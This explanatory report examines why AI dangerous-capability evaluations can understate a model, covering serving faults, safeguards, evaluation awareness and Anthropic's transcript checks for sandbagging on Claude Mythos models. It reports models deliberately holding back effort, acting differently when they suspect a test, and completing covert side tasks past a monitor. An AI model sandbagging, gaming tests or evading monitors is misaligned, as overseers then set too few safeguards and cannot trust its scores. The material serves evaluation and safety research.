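Some routines can catch a change before customers do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends requesting fixed model versions, running tests after even minor updates, and keeping a few canary tests, which check for characteristic behaviour. After problems of its own, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also promised a period of observation, followed by a gradual release, for any change that might reduce intelligence.

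Gradual release also helps with overlapping causes, because changes that start on different days are easier to tell apart. A company that has to release two changes together can give each one to a random half of its users, chosen separately for each change. About a quarter of users then have neither change, a quarter have both, and a quarter have each one alone. If the company also records each user's group, it can get all four scores needed to measure an interaction from ordinary use.

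## Acting on the diagnosis in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help towards catastrophic harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers set risk thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. A low score is evidence of safety because a model that fails the test tasks probably can't help much with the real ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that if the model was sandbagging, a dangerous model could be released with too few safeguards and without users or outside parties knowing. A server fault or a badly chosen setting during the test could have the same result.

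### What depends on a low score

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new kinds. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5 has reached CB-1, so it assumes that it has and applies the matching protections. It concluded that the model has not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

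A misleadingly low score would do little harm at CB-1, since the safeguards are already in place. At CB-2 it could change the decision.

Low scores can also affect how much testing a model gets. Anthropic did not fully reassess Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 against its threshold for automated research, because a more capable earlier model had already fallen below it. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may also skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. If a serving fault made a new frontier model look ordinary on general benchmarks, the developer could wrongly rely on the older model's result and skip the tests that would have exposed the mistake.

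### How much each cause leaves open

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 60% on a fixed set of risk-related tasks. A model that scored 70% in March now scores 50%. Whether the new score is reassuring depends on the cause:

| Cause of the low score | What the score still limits | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | Help from the faulty servers | The same weights after a repair |
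| Weak setting, prompt or harness | Help from that configuration | Anyone who can change it or build a better one |
| Limit imposed by the developer | Help to ordinary users, while the limit works | Vetted users and thieves of the weights |
| New weights that lost the skill | The new snapshot | The old snapshot, and the new one after more training |
| Harder test tasks | Performance on those tasks | The old tasks, on which the developer set the threshold |
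| Strategic underperformance | Nothing | Everyone |

Product faults can affect dangerous-capability tests as well as ordinary work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's capability. The teams' results may therefore understate what the model could contribute in a better setup.

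A change in the test software can move scores too. When Anthropic updated the software for a set of virology questions to support newer models' thinking and effort settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Both stayed far above 0.221, the average score of human experts and the level Anthropic considers notable. On a longer virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 where the notable level was 0.80, so a small fault could have pushed it below that level. That result mattered little because Anthropic already assumes CB-1 capability, but investigators should generally look hardest at scores close to a threshold.

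Even if the new weights really have lost a skill, the developer can't relax the safeguards on the old ones, which may still be in service or in storage. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloaded the old snapshot can keep using it. The old score may also be the misleading one if leaked answers inflated it.

Evaluators need to judge developer-imposed limits separately for each group of people who might use the model. Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers send flagged requests to a weaker Opus model, so when the classifiers work, an ordinary user gets roughly that model's level of help. Vetted users of Mythos 5, which has the same weights, can get more help. The number of vetted users can grow without any change to the model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations to apply for the less restricted version through recently expanded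 programmes.

Fable 5's scores with safeguards don't measure the danger from stolen weights, because someone who steals the weights can run them without the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by theft, though it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this.

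Strategic underperformance is the worst case because the size of the gap is up to the model. If a model that could score c deliberately gives up h points, the evaluator sees only

s = c − h

If a serving fault caused the drop, the evaluator can estimate the loss by running the same weights on a server without the fault. But if the model is holding back, a score of 50% shows only that its capability c is at least 50%. Strong performance on other subjects doesn't help the evaluator estimate c, because the model may hold back only where a high score would bring new restrictions.

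### The check on Mythos 5

Anthropic looked for this behaviour by having an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The sample contained:

- 1,700 transcripts from automated CB-1 biology tests, which used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5
- 500 from the final Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks
- 240 from the final Mythos 5 on AI research tasks.

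The grader scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for sandbagging, which covered signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, including cases where the model only considered them. It also gave a general score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed all nine cases that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for concern.

In six of the nine transcripts, the helpful-only model considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task, then decided to make a proper effort. In two others, its reasoning showed that it did not intend to try very hard at one harmful part of a biosecurity task. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this made the answers less helpful, because models often make similar compromises just to complete the rest of that task. It still found the stated motive concerning, since the same reluctance could hide capability elsewhere. In the ninth, the model declined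 to use a trick that would have unfairly improved a program's measured speed, an honest choice that may have lowered its score.

Some transcripts also showed that the model suspected a test. In one biology task, one reason it gave for helping was that the request seemed to come from an evaluation. Awareness of a test can therefore increase a model's willingness to show a dangerous skill as well as reduce it.

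Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging. It said the helpful-only model's reluctance made the biology results somewhat less certain, but thought a significant effect was unlikely for three reasons. In the cases it saw, the reluctance did not seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work. The helpful-only model also tends to point out weaknesses in its own answers, so experts working with it would probably notice any hesitation and overcome it. Finally, several of the most important results came from tasks that were not particularly harmful, so the model was unlikely to hold back on them.

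The counts support Anthropic's view that open reluctance had little effect. All eight cases of reluctance were among the 1,700 helpful-only transcripts, making up less than 0.5% of them. Even if every case had turned a success into a failure, the average success rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

The check is much weaker against a model that doesn't write down its intentions, because the grader had only the transcripts and nobody compared the suspect answers with the best the same model could do. The grader was also another Claude model, and Anthropic had earlier found that Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another instance of Claude had written them. Coverage was limited too. Anthropic says none of the sampled evaluations was critical to its decisions about thresholds, and it treated these evaluations as evidence of the model's general tendencies.

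The argument from harmless tasks is stronger. In one exercise, teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan the protection of a crop from disease, and two of the three teams without specialists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test, although six teams are too few for a precise estimate. A model that avoids helping with weapons would have no obvious reason to fail at protecting crops, though it might if it recognised what the exercise was for.

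Anthropic also ran about 1,450 simulated investigations of the helpful-only model's behaviour. Its safety-related behaviour differed from the final model's in few ways, but its actions matched its stated views less well. It would write that an AI should not help with misuse, then help anyway. This suggests that its objections seldom lowered its scores. The mismatch also makes the model's written reasoning, which the transcript check depended on, a less reliable guide to what the model does.

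### Checks on other Claude models

*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an earlier check of the same kind, and Anthropic ran a smaller one on Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | What they showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1,000 | 20 | One possible case of sandbagging |
| Mythos 5 | 2,440 | 9 | Eight cases of reluctance in the helpful-only model |
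| Mythos 5.1 | 800 | 1 | Garbled output, with no sign of intent |

For Mythos 5.1, the sample was 500 biology transcripts from a helpful-only version and 300 cybersecurity transcripts. None scored above 1 for sandbagging. If the grader never missed a case, this result would put the true rate of sandbagging below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Nobody knows how often the grader misses cases, so the real limit is higher.

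More recent models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits tested conduct rather than dangerous skills, so the 43% can't be read as a rate of sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

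Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's awareness of being tested affected its conduct. It weakened three internal signals associated with that awareness and reran 200 scenarios. Weakening one signal clearly reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased misbehaviour, though altering some unrelated control signals increased misbehaviour by a similar amount. Repeating the biology tests with this method would give more direct evidence about sandbagging. If weakening the test-awareness signals raised scores and altering the controls didn't, the original scores would be too low.

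### What helpful-only testing adds

A model that refuses a dangerous task gets a low score whether or not it has the skill. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model), its uplift trials and its automated CB-1 tests. The automated CB-2 tests and the crop exercise did not cause refusals, so Anthropic ran them on the final model.

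The helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the final Mythos 5's, though it expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, but the later training might have added skills, and the training that removed refusals might have damaged some.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 may show such damage. Experts found that the model gave over-optimistic plans and made large numerical errors, and Anthropic noted that these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts tested. If so, that version was somewhat weaker than the one vetted users received.

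A developer can check this by giving both versions harmless questions from the same field, which neither has a reason to refuse. If the final model scores 80% and the helpful-only version 74%, the helpful-only version's score on harmful tasks is probably a little low too, though not necessarily by exactly six points.

### Using the best elicited score

For a threshold decision, the developer should treat the highest valid score that the model has reached under any setup as its capability. The reason for the lower scores doesn't matter for this purpose. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores with different prompts, servers, tools and training, the estimate is

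C = max(s₁, s₂, …)

The developer should count the model as below the threshold only if C is below it by more than the likely error. Here are some invented results on 200 tasks, again with a threshold of 60%:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Public product | 41% |
| Repaired server, high effort | 50% |
| Safeguards removed as well | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on a few demonstrations as well | 57% |

The best score is 57%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 63%, so the developer can't yet say that the model is below 60%. To conclude this, the developer doesn't need to know whether the last two points came from better formatting, a new skill or the end of deliberate underperformance.

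The first score isn't enough because it can underestimate a model. Anthropic concluded that this had happened with Mythos 5 on a test of how often a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5's success rate was near zero when the monitor could read its reasoning, but an automated search then found a prompt that raised the rate to 9.2%. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic searched for prompts again, tried all of them on every model in the comparison, and reported each model's best result.

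The same reasoning applies when people do the testing. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third found it very weak and rated it 0. The average is 2, but a dangerous user needs only the kind of help that the first two got. Ratings like these are subjective, so someone else should check the high ones before the developer relies on them.

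Taking the maximum introduces its own upward bias. If five setups are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.5 points, the highest score will be about four points too high on average. Rerunning the winning setup on fresh tasks removes most of this bias. The developer should also exclude scores that came from leaked answers or a faulty grader.

A high score may still be weak evidence of real danger. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

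Errors on the cautious side also harm customers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers lose that performance whether or not the underlying model was dangerous enough to justify the loss.

The rule also needs a threshold that someone can compare with a score. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what kind of result would have met the threshold. In the biology exercise, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a rule set in advance, a developer could give more weight to the considerable rise in estimated time or to the still-low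 feasibility scores, whichever it preferred.

### Training on demonstrations, and the objections

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, advise developers to remove possible sandbagging by training the model on correct demonstrations of the test task. In their auditing game, this worked but training on other tasks did not.

Anthropic's test of hidden side tasks fits that pattern. The company also fine-tuned Mythos 5 on successful attempts from a different benchmark, which raised the success rate less than the best prompt did and made the model decline the side task more often. Developers therefore have reason to try both prompting and training, and to use the higher score.

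The first objection is that every test needs its own correct demonstrations, which may be hard to get. The auditing game's rules allowed up to sixteen, all written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A company testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to write them, so experts would have to. For a weapons task, a correct solution would be dangerous to keep. Harmless tasks that need the same skills would be safer, but the less they resemble the real test, the less likely training on them is to work.

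Outside evaluators often can't train the model. METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced models, had API access for ten working days for its review of Claude Opus 5.5. It focused on whether the model could speed up AI research, and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

Another objection is that training may teach the model a skill it didn't have. Whether that matters depends on who might misuse the model. Someone who stole the weights could do the same training, so the score after training is the right one for judging the risk from theft. The best score from prompting is more relevant to the risk from ordinary customers, who can only send prompts.

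False alarms from training matter much less when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than when accusing it of sandbagging. An honest model that improves after one demonstration can now do more of the tasks, and the developer should plan for that.

The more dangerous error would be missing a model that keeps its skill hidden even after training. A developer can't rule this out by adding more methods, but it can install safeguards that don't depend on the score. Anthropic put its new biology classifiers on Fable 5 even though it judged the model below CB-2. It has kept them on Fable 5.1 and, according to its September system card, on Opus 5.5.

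### What the law requires

Anthropic's compliance framework covers both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU code comes closest to making good elicitation a duty. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, to reduce the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, so a developer worried about theft by a state can't rely on a few simple prompts.

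Signatories also have to update their risk report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools. A server fault that temporarily lowers a score would not normally require an update, but discovering that an earlier test badly understated the model's capabilities could, because the argument for releasing the model may no longer hold.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method of elicitation. They must also publish a new report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

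Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An ordinary capability drop doesn't qualify, but deliberate failure on a routine biology evaluation might. The developer would need evidence of deception to know that it had an incident to report, and a recovered score doesn't provide that evidence.
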